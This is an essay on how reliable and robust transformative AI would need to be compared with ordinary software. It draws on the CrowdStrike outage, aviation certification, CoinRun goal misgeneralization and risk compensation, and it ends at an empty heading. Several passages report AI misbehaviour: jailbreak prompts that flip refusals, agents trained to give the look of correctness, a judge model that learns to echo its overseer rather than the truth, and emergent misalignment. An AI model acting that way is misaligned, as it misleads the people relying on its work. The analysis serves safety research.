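# How reliable and robust transformative AI would need to be, compared with ordinary software

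## The claim, and the record of ordinary software

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some researchers hold that it could be beneficial only if it were far more reliable and robust than today's conventional software. Reliability is the probability that a system does its required job for a stated time under stated conditions. Robustness is how well a system keeps working when conditions differ from those its makers built and tested it for. Conventional software means programs that follow explicit instructions written by people or by tools they direct, such as a spreadsheet, a payroll system or the controller in a washing machine.

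The claim rests on five premises, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting others.

1. Transformative AI will act at large scale, in settings where some failures are severe or irreversible.
2. If it failed as often as ordinary software does, it would do more harm than good.
3. Much lower failure rates are achievable for AI.
4. With such rates, and with acceptable aims, transformative AI would be beneficial.
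5. Such rates will not come without deliberate work.

If AI acts at that scale, and ordinary failure rates would then do net harm, AI must be highly reliable to do more good than harm. This is true whether or not engineers can make it that reliable. Someone who thinks they can't should conclude that nobody ought to deploy such systems where failure is severe. The fourth premise mentions aims because a system that never malfunctions can still do harm when its developers or users give it a bad goal. The last premise concerns money and effort. An engineer may accept all the other premises and still expect customers to demand reliable AI and companies to supply it.

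### Where the concern came from

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which first appeared in AI Magazine in 2015, is an early statement of the claim. It uses "robust" in a stronger sense than engineers usually do, to mean a guarantee of benefit, under which AI systems "must do what we want them to do." More than 8,000 people have signed the accompanying open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which has the same title.

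They sorted the ways a system can fall short into four areas of research. Verification means proving that a system satisfies stated formal properties, which they summarize as "Did I build the system right?" Validity is the question "Did I build the right system?", which matters because a system can meet its formal requirements and still behave badly. Security covers manipulation by outsiders, and control covers people's ability to correct a system once it is running.

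The gap between verification and validity matters most for the claim. A proof about an AI system shows that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the system's behaviour satisfies certain requirements. But the assumptions may be false in the real world, or the requirements may be the wrong ones. Russell and colleagues gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its own container, it will follow its instructions perfectly by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

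Russell and colleagues compared this research to home insurance, which is worth buying even when a fire is unlikely. They said the research is worth doing if there is a non-negligible chance of AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks. That argument justifies funding the research, but it does not establish that AI with ordinary failure rates would do net harm, and they named no failure rate that would be low enough. The stronger claim therefore needs evidence about how ordinary software fails and how much damage the failures cause.

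### How conventional software is made, and why people put up with it

A programmer writes exact instructions, called source code, and a program called a compiler translates them into a form the machine can run. Colleagues read the code, and testers run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with what they wanted. After release, users run it on inputs the testers didn't choose, some users report what broke, and the maker sends out a patch that replaces the faulty part. Engineers distinguish faults from failures, as Khlaaf (2023) explains in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. A fault is a defect in the program, and a failure is the program's inability to do its required job. A failure can occur when an input causes the program to run into a fault, so a fault can stay in a program for years without causing a failure.

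Software also fails differently from hardware. A bearing wears out at a rate that engineers can measure and average over many bearings. Software does not wear out, and its failures are what Khlaaf calls systematic, meaning that they come from the design and only a change to the design removes them. Two copies of a program contain the same faults, so the same input in the same circumstances will generally make both fail.

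Many faults survive testing. Techdirt's *Frequent Errors In Scientific Software May Undermine Many Published Results* includes an estimate that delivered code averages 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines across the industry, and that even the most careful industrial practice rarely gets below one per thousand. The estimate is old and rough. Taken at face value, it means a program of a million lines would ship with 15,000 to 50,000 errors, or about 1,000 if its makers were unusually careful.

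Users have long known this and joked about it. MIT Technology Review's *Why Software Is So Bad* (2002) repeats a joke in which a car executive says that if cars were like software, they would crash twice a day and the service line would tell drivers to reinstall the engine. The article predicted that innovation, lawsuits and regulation would soon fix the problem. People tolerate faults partly because most failures do little harm. A software developer in CBS News' *Software Bugs Can Be Lethal* switches a beeping dishwasher off and on again, just as with a crashed computer. There is also a commercial reason. According to the business magazine CFO, software firms write code fast, catch what bugs they can before the shipping date and leave customers to find the rest, although stricter methods, such as having programmers work in pairs, can produce remarkably clean code at the first attempt. Experts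 in the CBS report also said that code could be much more reliable if the industry were willing to make it so. Ordinary software is therefore a poor guide to the best that engineers can do, because it reflects what buyers have accepted.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-documented recent failure of everyday software happened on July 19, 2024. CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can halt the whole machine. The company regularly sends Falcon small files of new patterns to look for. Because these files contain only data and no code, CrowdStrike could distribute them quickly to keep up with attackers.

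CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. In February 2024 the company added a new kind of pattern. The file that defined it listed 21 input fields, but the code that fed it supplied only 20. This caused no problems for five months because every pattern the company sent out had a wildcard, meaning "match anything", in the last field, so the program never read that field. On July 19 the company sent out two new patterns, and one had a real value to match in field 21. The program tried to read a twenty-first entry from a list of 20, reached memory it wasn't allowed to access, and crashed Windows along with itself.

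Several checks had failed to catch the fault. CrowdStrike had run 12 automated test cases on the new kind of pattern, but the test data had a wildcard in field 21 every time. The new kind of pattern had also passed a stress test. A separate program that validates each new file relied on the definition, so it assumed that 21 inputs would arrive. Earlier patterns of the same kind had worked in production, which gave further grounds for confidence. The company then sent the file out without a staged rollout, in which a small group of machines gets an update first and the rest get it only if nothing goes wrong.

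About 8.5 million Windows devices went down, less than one percent of all Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The effects were disproportionate because large enterprises that run critical services use CrowdStrike's Falcon software. TechTarget reported that airlines halted services and that the outage disrupted hospitals and government agencies.

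The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked what makes anyone think we are ready for AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) if one bug can take down airlines, banks and retailers. His argument bears on the second premise and has some force. The outage shows that a common kind of mistake has large effects when millions of machines run the same code and receive the same update at once, and copies of an AI model would share their faults in the same way.

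But the repair is a reason not to read too much into the outage. By July 29 about 99% of the affected company's Windows sensors were online again. On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike wrote a compile-time check for the number of fields. Six days later it added a check on the length of the list, and it also introduced staged rollouts. All of these were standard techniques before the crash. The harm was widespread and expensive, but most of it was reversible, and businesses kept using both Windows and Falcon. For ordinary failure rates to make transformative AI harmful on balance, its failures would have to be harder to undo than this one, or frequent enough to outweigh much larger benefits. The second premise therefore depends heavily on the first.

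### The flaws of 2026

No comparable public tally exists for ordinary bugs across the industry, but security researchers do catalogue vulnerabilities, the flaws that an attacker could exploit. The security firm VulnCheck counted more than 40,000 new ones in 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025*. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reported that VulnCheck's count for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November and that researchers had found most of these flaws with the help of AI.

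On October 13, 2026, Microsoft released fixes for 1,413 vulnerabilities in Windows and other products, according to Kovacs (2026), *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*. In all of 2020, the previous record year, it fixed 1,261. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, reports that September's batch of nearly 1,000 was about ten times the normal monthly number, and that Microsoft credits large language models for the volume of discoveries. The surge followed the release of powerful cybersecurity models by Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in the year, according to The Stack's *Microsoft shatters Patch Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released* (2026).

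These counts reflect how thoroughly people search for faults as much as they reflect quality. Better tools found faults already in the Windows code, some of them presumably there for years, so the tenfold rise in a few months reflects what earlier testing missed more than any decline in quality. The counts also don't show whether software will become more reliable. The developer Lawson (2026), in *You can just choose how many bugs you want now*, thinks AI tools may bring either a "reliability renaissance" or the same overall bugginess spread over more apps with more features.

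Attackers ignore most of these flaws. VulnCheck found that they had exploited 422 of the vulnerabilities from 2025, about one percent. *Les failles de sécurité détectées par l'IA ne s'avèrent pas plus faciles*, a report on the French site Developpez.com, gives a share of 1.3% for flaws that AI tools discovered, much the same as for flaws found by other methods. Most of the 78 or more flaws that Microsoft rated critical in October would have let an attacker run code of their choice on the victim's machine, but only one flaw in the entire October batch was already under attack. By then, the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities had gained 26 Microsoft entries in 2026, while Microsoft had issued more than 4,000 fixes that year.

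Everyday software stays usable with thousands of known faults, and an unknown number of others, because few of them cause serious trouble and a patch usually arrives in time. Both conditions can weaken. Loupia reports that attackers now exploit flaws faster. Krebs notes that companies often have to test each update before installing it, in case the fix breaks something else, and that batches of this size strain the teams that do the testing. A later patch also can't help people already harmed by an irreversible failure.

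### Flight-control software

Some conventional software is far more dependable. On a modern airliner, software moves the control surfaces in response to the pilot's inputs, and a failure at the wrong moment could kill everyone on board. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes how the aviation industry certifies such systems. Engineers first analyse every function of the aircraft under a guideline called ARP 4754, decide how critical it is, and set an acceptable probability of failure. For flight control the limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would need to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to accumulate that many hours.

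The limit applies to the function as a whole, including its sensors, computers and backups. For the code, engineers follow a standard known as DO-178, whose current version is DO-178C. It governs the entire process of development. Developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it, and they must demonstrate that the program does its intended job under all foreseeable conditions. Compare CrowdStrike's field 21, which no test had ever exercised with a real value. (A few programs go further and carry a mathematical proof that they meet their specification.)

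Levy and Perl state that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under this standard. The record is impressive, but it depends heavily on what counts as a software failure. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to readings from one faulty sensor. The software met its requirements, but the requirements were badly wrong, which in the terms of Russell and colleagues is a failure of validity rather than verification.

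"Ordinary software" is too broad a standard of comparison, because it covers both Windows and flight-control software. Engineers in at least one industry, aviation, have already made software far more reliable than Windows, through slow and costly work that regulators require. Making transformative AI far more reliable than flight-control software would mean exceeding what the most careful branch of software engineering delivers. The claim is therefore most plausible when the comparison is with everyday software. Even then, aviation gives the third premise only limited support, because flight-control code has a narrow job, its engineers can list the conditions it will meet, and people specified its behaviour in writing.

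### When behaviour comes from data

Developers don't write down the behaviour of a large language model in that way. They choose a structure for the model and training data, and an algorithm then adjusts a huge set of numbers until the model's output fits the data well. Manheim (2024), in *AI Is Not Software*, concluded that calling such systems "software" is misleading. Critics replied that this was overstated, because the program that runs a model is ordinary code and gives the same output every time for the same input and random numbers. A chess program built on a neural network and one built on written rules do the same job for their opponent. The critics are right that these systems are software, but the systems' behaviour still comes from training rather than written rules, and that changes what engineers can do after a failure.

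Boyd Kane (2025), in *Why your boss isn't worried about AI*, collects beliefs that are true of regular software and false of AI. One is that bugs are mistakes in the code, which a clever person can find by reading it. CrowdStrike's engineers found their bug this way and could name the field, the list and the missing check. When a language model makes an error of reasoning, it usually can't be traced to a particular place like this. The behaviour comes from the combined effect of much of the training data, which nobody has read in full. Kane calculates that one person would need more than 85,000 years to read FineWeb, a popular dataset of some 11 trillion words. He describes researchers' understanding of what happens inside models as partial, with significant gaps.

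Another belief, that a bug once fixed stays fixed, does not reliably hold for AI models. Developers who find a model misbehaving can train it further on examples of good behaviour and then try the troublesome prompts again. If the model now answers well, they have learned something about those prompts, but someone may still find an untried wording that brings the old behaviour back. Levy and Perl cite experiments in which minor changes to the syntax of a harmful request, with its meaning unchanged, moved leading language models between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time.

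This contrast has exceptions. Kane admits in a footnote that the statements about regular software break down for parallel programs, for distributed systems, and where software interacts with human processes. Old bugs also come back in conventional software, which is why programmers keep tests to catch them. CrowdStrike, too, had learned only about the inputs it tried. But its engineers could afterwards add a check that compares the length of the list with the number of the field, and that check works for every pattern file anyone could send. Retraining gives no comparable assurance about untested prompts.

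The third difference is that nobody has fully stated the intended behaviour for most of what a general-purpose model does. Wolfram points out in *Towards a Theory of Bugs* that a program has bugs only relative to a specification, an exact statement of what it must and must not do. In one of his examples, two very simple abstract machines seem to compute the same function until the input reaches 27, when their results diverge. Whether that is a bug depends on which function somebody wanted. For a payroll program, the tax rules settle most such questions. According to Kane, developers know how to train a model to meet narrow, testable requirements, such as speaking English, but cannot guarantee that it will meet a general one, such as never telling a user to commit a crime.

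Conventional programs often lack a complete specification too, and Russell and colleagues observed that writing a correct one can be harder than writing correct code. The problem is larger for general-purpose AI because its makers do not limit what people use it for. Khlaaf argues that developers should state the conditions under which a system is meant to work properly, as makers of self-driving cars do when they list the roads, weather and speeds their vehicles can handle. Khlaaf finds that without such limits, a general model has too many possible applications for anyone to evaluate its risk in practice. Calculating its failure rate also requires deciding which answers count as failures and what range of uses to include.

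## What reliability and robustness mean, and what they leave out

An AI system's reported failure rate depends on what counts as a failure and where people look for one. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions (the range of inputs and environments the claim covers), and documented evidence. Engineers often express reliability in nines, where three nines means a success rate of 99.9% and five nines means 99.999%. A buyer can learn almost nothing from the number of nines without the definition, conditions and evidence behind it.

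Companies that test self-driving cars in California report disengagements, the occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues examined 479 disengagements that four companies reported between December 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement is not a crash, and handing control to a person may be the safest thing to do. Counting disengagements as failures therefore gives a very different figure from counting crashes. The companies also rank differently by total disengagements than by disengagements per mile. No figure from these tests shows how the cars would perform under other conditions.

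People can disagree even about what counts as failure in systems that write and reason. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the system reached it by invalid reasoning. They count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the question to a person. A test that scores only final answers would score both cases the opposite way. What counts as failure also depends on what "the system" includes. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The repair is wrong, even though each part may look fine on its own.

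Evidence that a system is reliable also stops applying when the system or its conditions change. CrowdStrike's five months without trouble were no evidence of how its software would handle the first pattern without a wildcard in its last field.

### Conditions that nobody tested

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses a car to distinguish reliability from robustness. On a warm, dry indoor track, the car works 99.99% of the time. In cold rain, it might work 10% of the time, or never. The first figure is accurate for the track, and more laps would make it more precise, but they wouldn't show how the car performs in rain. Rain is an example of distribution shift, a systematic difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Byrnes accepts that developers can make a language model 99.99% reliable at a specific task in a specific situation. But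 models sometimes misbehave in strange situations, and years of work have not produced one that resists all jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules.

A system can also be robust without being very reliable, like an old jeep that fails to start one morning in fifty, whether it is snowing or sunny.

If rain is added to the stated conditions, reliability can account for it without a separate term, robustness. If half the runs took place in rain, the car's overall reliability would be about 55%. This works only for conditions that somebody has thought to list. Robustness matters most for the conditions nobody listed, and transformative AI would produce many of them, because a technology that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did will also change the world in which it has to work.

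Security is robustness against people who search for inputs or actions that make a system fail. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 gets a chatbot to explain how to commit a crime. Someone who asks once, in a phrasing picked at random, has a 0.01% chance of getting the explanation. A program that tries 10,000 random phrasings has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, which its owner can then reuse. The chatbot is 99.99% reliable for the person who asks once, but it is a poor barrier against someone who runs such a program. A system can also be secure without being robust in general. For example, a lock that no burglar can pick may still freeze in cold weather.

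### People as part of the system

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich uses a much broader definition. In *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, he calls an AI system robust if it remains safe and successful in spite of:

- a problem that its makers formulated wrongly
- mistakes in its models, whether people wrote them or the system learned them
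- faulty sensors
- changes to the system itself or to the world around it
- mistakes by the people who operate it
- teamwork that falls apart among those people
- attacks by hackers

The human items are less familiar to most engineers than the sensor failures and the changes in the world, but one of Dietterich's cases shows why he included them. The crew of the warship USS John McCain thought that a single slider controlled both engines, when it controlled only one. The ship turned into the path of another vessel and they collided. If the slider's job was to control whichever engine its settings assigned to it, it worked correctly, but the ship as a whole, including its crew and its confusing controls, still failed. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) concluded that the people and the AI together must achieve high reliability. This would require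 the working habits of high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous operations for years with very few serious accidents.

The broad definition has the advantage of counting harm whatever its cause, since a crash is just as bad for a passenger if the pilot misunderstood the autopilot as if the autopilot failed. But reliability in this sense is much harder to measure, because a laboratory can test a slider a million times and can't do the same with the breakdown of a crew at sea. The definition also makes the AI's developers responsible for what people they have never met do with it.

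Dietterich did not think even this was enough to justify handing over control. Being trustworthy, he wrote, "is more than being predictable and reliable." A trusted member of a team must also act on behalf of the team's goals and interests, keep the team informed, and return control when it can't do these things.

### Working well toward the wrong aim

Alignment is how well an AI system's aims match what its developers or users intend. An aim here is the outcome that the system's behaviour steers toward across different situations, and a system can have one without consciousness or desire. A household robot that always attempts the right task but drops one plate in ten is aligned and unreliable.

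The reverse case matters more for the claim. Suppose the owners of a video service want to recommend videos that viewers will be glad they watched, but they train the recommendation system on clicks. The system is consistent, because it gives the same viewer the same list every time, and robust, because it works as well in Brazil as in Norway. It is also well calibrated, because viewers click on 30% of the videos to which it assigns a 30% chance of a click. These properties don't help the owners achieve their goal if viewers regret watching the videos they are most likely to click.

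Whether this system is reliable depends on the requirement. It almost never fails at predicting clicks, but it may fail most of the time at serving viewers. The robot vacuum that dumps its dirt in order to clean it up again has the same problem. If the requirement were complete, every alignment failure would also be a reliability failure. In practice, developers test what they can measure, so a system can score 99.999% on those tests even though nobody has tested whether it meets the rest of the requirement.

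An aligned system can still cause harm. A system that faithfully carries out a fraudster's plans, for example, is aligned with its user. This is why the fourth premise requires *acceptable* aims.

### The CoinRun agent

The recommendation system did what its training rewarded, but its owners had rewarded the wrong thing. A system can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct. In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one.

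The classic demonstration, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), uses a simple video game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward, to train an agent (a program that chooses actions) to play the game. The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

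They distinguished this from a failure of capability, in which the character dies or gets stuck. A score alone can make the two hard to tell apart. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and reports that the agent got the moved coin about 59% of the time. A baseline agent got it 55.5% of the time, since a character can hit a coin by accident on its way past. The small difference may reflect only a better ability to avoid monsters and lava, rather than partial success in learning to pursue the coin.

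This happened because "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" required the same moves in every training level, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general version in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an agent robustly capable if, for some goal, it behaves optimally under every shift in its environment. If two goals require the same behaviour throughout training but very different behaviour elsewhere, and the training method does not favour one robustly capable agent over another, training may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The proof shows that this can happen but does not estimate how often. Real training methods do favour some agents over others, which can help or hurt. In CoinRun it hurt, apparently because moving right was easier to learn.

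Langosco and colleagues also found that the agent went for the coin far more often when they placed it randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. More varied training therefore works if developers know what to vary, and here they knew because they had created the problem on purpose.

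The two goals can be harder to separate in language models. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer who makes no mistakes during training. The goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" earn the same reward in training. They lead to different answers only later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to spot, which is where people would most want the AI's help. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) raises a similar worry about systems that carry out long tasks: training on feedback may reward the appearance of correctness, and a small difference in objective can affect many later actions before anyone detects it. Developers can have a second model check each step, but most evidence for such checks comes from mathematics problems, and it doesn't show that they catch an agent with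 the wrong overall objective.

More recent experiments suggest that the goals are at least not random. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze-running agents to seek objects of particular shapes and colours, some in one stage and some in two. They then tested each agent on 276 unfamiliar pairs of objects. A single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores, so the agents' preferences were largely coherent. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second. Brown and Young could also predict much of this behaviour from an agent's training history. These results are encouraging, but they come from small networks in mazes of 64 squares. In large language models, researchers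 have seen training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, cause misbehaviour across many others. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists this phenomenon alongside goal misgeneralization as a case of unintended generalization.

Robustness can make a wrong aim more dangerous, because a robust system keeps pursuing its goal outside its training conditions, where a fragile one tends to break down. Langosco and colleagues argue that incompetence brings only the risk of accidents, whereas an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. This understates the danger of accidents, which can also be catastrophic when the stakes are high enough. But their point still refutes any version of the fourth premise that leaves out aims.

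### A climb to Armageddon

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) go further in *AI safety: A climb to Armageddon?* and argue that safety measures may do harm even when they work. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher before she fell, and the fall would then kill her instead of breaking a few bones.

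The argument about AI has four premises:

1. **Certain Failure:** a safety failure will occur. The authors suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. **Getting Worse:** the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. **Comparison:** if we provide safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
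4. **Common Decency:** we should not do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this argument as a puzzle. They expect most people to find the conclusion hard to accept, and they challenge readers to say which premise is false. They exempt safety measures that don't let the technology become more dangerous, such as sterilizing surgical instruments.

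The response they call Optimism rejects Certain Failure. They point out that making disasters rarer isn't enough, because a longer wait means AI will be more powerful when disaster comes. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, and they give three reasons to doubt that it will. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, which can realistically be made only so reliable. Safety is also harder than destruction because it needs precision, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard is harder than hitting the board. And even if AI helps safety keep pace on average, a brief period in which safety falls behind the capacity for harm could be enough for disaster.

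These are good reasons to expect difficulty, but they don't make failure certain. If the chance of failure is 1% every year, failure becomes 63% likely within a century and practically certain in the long run. If the chance starts at 1% and halves each year, the total chance of ever failing stays below 2%. A ceiling on reliability would rule out the second pattern, since the yearly risk could never fall below a fixed level. But the height of the ceiling would still matter a great deal. At a constant risk of one in a million a year, the chance of failure takes about 690,000 years to reach 50%. The certainty of eventual failure is a weak reason to refuse protection over such a period, unless the harm from waiting also grows without limit.

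Mitigation is the response that AI will fail but Getting Worse is false, because people can limit the damage, much as a net limits a fall. Cappelen and colleagues reply that undoing harm is even harder than preventing it, and that nothing can undo a death. But they concede that a climber may go higher and still be safer if someone fixes handles to the rock face, because she is less likely to fall and can grab a handle if she does. Many ordinary reliability measures also make failures both less likely and less harmful. For example, the staged rollout that CrowdStrike introduced after its outage makes a bad update less likely to reach everyone and limits the number of machines that go down when an update is bad.

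Cappelen and colleagues say their third response, Holism, challenges Comparison because it considers the whole course of events and not only the first disaster. One version holds that a serious first failure would teach people enough to prevent later ones, and another that the benefits of AI outweigh even a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same reasoning applies to every new climb, and that nobody can be confident about such large benefits. The most convincing version uses their example of a terrorist who plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city. You can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack much bigger, but you clearly should save it. The example is consistent with Comparison, since the first attack is worse if you help. It instead undermines the step from a worse first disaster to a worse world, which belongs to Getting Worse. Cappelen and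 colleagues grant that the matter is complicated if a catastrophe is coming whatever we do, but they think it implausible that we could be sure of that.

The climber analogy also obscures the option of stopping. A reader in the forum discussion *AI safety a climb to Armageddon* objected that the main safety measure some campaigners want is a pause in development. A pause would stop the climb, and the argument gives no reason to oppose one.

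### When safety leads to more risk

The Comparison premise has a counterpart in economics called risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer technology by using it more dangerously. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The essay *Notes on risk compensation* gives a simple model for an AI developer. Let *S* be the amount of safety work and *C* the capability of the system the developer deploys. The probability that no catastrophe follows is e^(−C/S), and the developer values that outcome at *C* + *k*, where *k* is how much better life without AI would be than a catastrophe. A catastrophe counts as zero. The developer therefore chooses *C* to maximize

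e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

The best choice is *C* = *S* − *k* when *S* is larger than *k*, which makes the probability of survival e^(−(1 − k/S)). If *k* is 1 and *S* is 2, that probability is 61%. Doubling the safety work to 4 lowers it to 47%, because the developer triples the capability of what it deploys. If *k* is zero, the probability stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does.

These results depend on the chosen formula and assume that the developer is holding back. If a developer is already deploying the most capable system it can build, more safety reduces the risk, because the developer can't offset it by deploying a more capable system. *Announcing the SPT model web app for AI governance*, which describes a model of competing companies, reports the same exception. The essay on risk compensation offers a guess that safety concerns were restraining developers very little when it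 was written, and suggests that this might change as systems came to offer huge benefits and huge risks. So Comparison may be true of cautious developers but not of reckless ones.

The forum post *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* argues that leaders are unlikely to deploy AI while they can see unsolved problems, so fixing the visible problems may bring deployment forward before the hidden ones are solved. Work on reliability is especially likely to have this effect because unreliability is easy to see, as when a system crashes during a demonstration. A goal that diverges from the intended one only in unfamiliar situations can stay hidden. Several commenters replied that companies release models despite obvious unsolved problems, in which case fixing those problems would not speed up deployment. The post favours making hidden problems visible, which would help whether or not the commenters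 are right.

### Trusting a system that rarely fails

Users can also offset safety improvements by paying less attention. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes automation research that distinguishes two kinds of error, following incorrect advice and missing problems that the machine didn't flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of such over-reliance in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though the size and persistence of the effect vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. One of the 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thinks that people "lose their sense of suspicion over time" because generative AI is nearly always accurate.

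People may stop checking an AI system's work as it becomes more reliable, which can more than cancel the improvement. Suppose a system makes a serious error in one task out of 100, and the people who check its work catch 95% of the errors, so one task in 2,000 goes wrong. If developers make the system ten times more reliable, but the checkers stop looking because they hardly ever find anything, one task in 1,000 goes wrong, twice as many as before.

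In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people worked on 122 low-confidence items with and without AI help. One form of help raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and had no statistically significant effect where it was wrong (a 5.3-point change). But when people saw the model's outputs directly, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Because the AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 items, the experiment is better evidence that people struggle to spot errors than that they become careless after a long run of correct answers.

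Evidence on carelessness comes mainly from older automation. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) cites findings that people pay less attention to automated channels and can come to trust a system more or less than its reliability warrants. People can also over-trust a system that lacks a good record. Dietterich describes a new Patriot air-defence crew with unfamiliar equipment and a broken radio link. Their system misidentified a returning British fighter jet as an incoming missile, and the crew trusted it and fired, killing two people.

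*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes a design for highly reliable AI agents, but warns that their success may lead people to rely on them too much, and insists that humans keep checking them. Those checks will work only if people keep paying attention. According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, it helps if people make their own decision before they see the AI's. Dietterich proposed that AI systems monitor their human teams for complacency and halt operations when they detect it.

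A modest improvement in reliability can backfire if it leads people to trust the system too much and check less. But if people use the system for the same tasks, the errors that get through can never outnumber the errors it makes, so a large enough improvement will still leave them safer. In the example above, a system that failed once in 10,000 tasks would be safer than the original arrangement even if nobody checked anything. This supports the demand for *far* greater reliability, provided people don't also hand over riskier work. Greater reliability doesn't protect against a wrong aim, however, because people who have stopped checking will miss that too.

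### Whether "robust" should cover aims

A system can be robust in the engineers' sense without being beneficial. The CoinRun agent is a small example, and a robust system with a harmful goal would be a serious one. The fourth premise closes the largest gap by also requiring acceptable aims. It still assumes that developers won't offset the gain by deploying something riskier, and that users will keep their trust in proportion. It is therefore reasonable to expect the premise to hold in a well-run world, but this isn't guaranteed.

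Russell and colleagues avoided the problem by using "robust" to mean that AI systems must do what we want. Dietterich's definition partly does the same, because it covers errors in how the problem is formulated, and a mistaken objective is one such error. If "robust" is defined this broadly, the fourth premise is close to true by definition.

The third premise, that engineers can achieve the necessary failure rates, then becomes the difficult one. Aviation's strict failure limits apply to functions with written requirements. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often an AI system's aims will remain acceptable in untested situations. Someone who uses the wide sense of "robust" to argue that robust AI would be beneficial, and then cites aircraft to show that it is possible, has switched to a narrower sense of the word.

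The claim still holds under the wider definition, but it becomes more demanding and needs evidence about the AI's aims. Some philosophers doubt that anyone will find such evidence. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics, defend their doubts that anyone can align very powerful AI. Friedl and colleagues proved a narrower claim, that no training method relying only on feedback about an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. Their theorem does not rule out methods that make honesty likely, or methods that examine the model's internals.

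## How low the failure rate would have to be

Safety engineers usually estimate the harm from failures as a product of three quantities:

expected harm = failure rate × number of actions × severity.

The failure rate is the share of actions that go seriously wrong, and severity is the average harm when one does. A failure rate means little without the severity and the number of actions. For example, a surgeon who performs 300 operations a year and makes a fatal mistake in one out of a million would kill a patient less than once every 3,000 years, on average.

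Suppose instead that AI systems take ten billion actions a day, a little more than one for each person on Earth. At one severe failure per million actions, they would cause 10,000 severe failures every day. Ten billion actions a day is 3.65 trillion a year, so keeping severe failures below one a year would require a failure rate below about 3 in 10 trillion, which is more than twelve nines of reliability.

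These figures are only illustrative, but the first premise's claim about scale is easy to accept, since AI that transforms the economy will do an enormous amount of work. Its claim about severity is less certain, because people can choose what they let AI do, and errors in ten billion draft emails a day are much less dangerous than errors in ten billion prescriptions.

### When failures outweigh benefits

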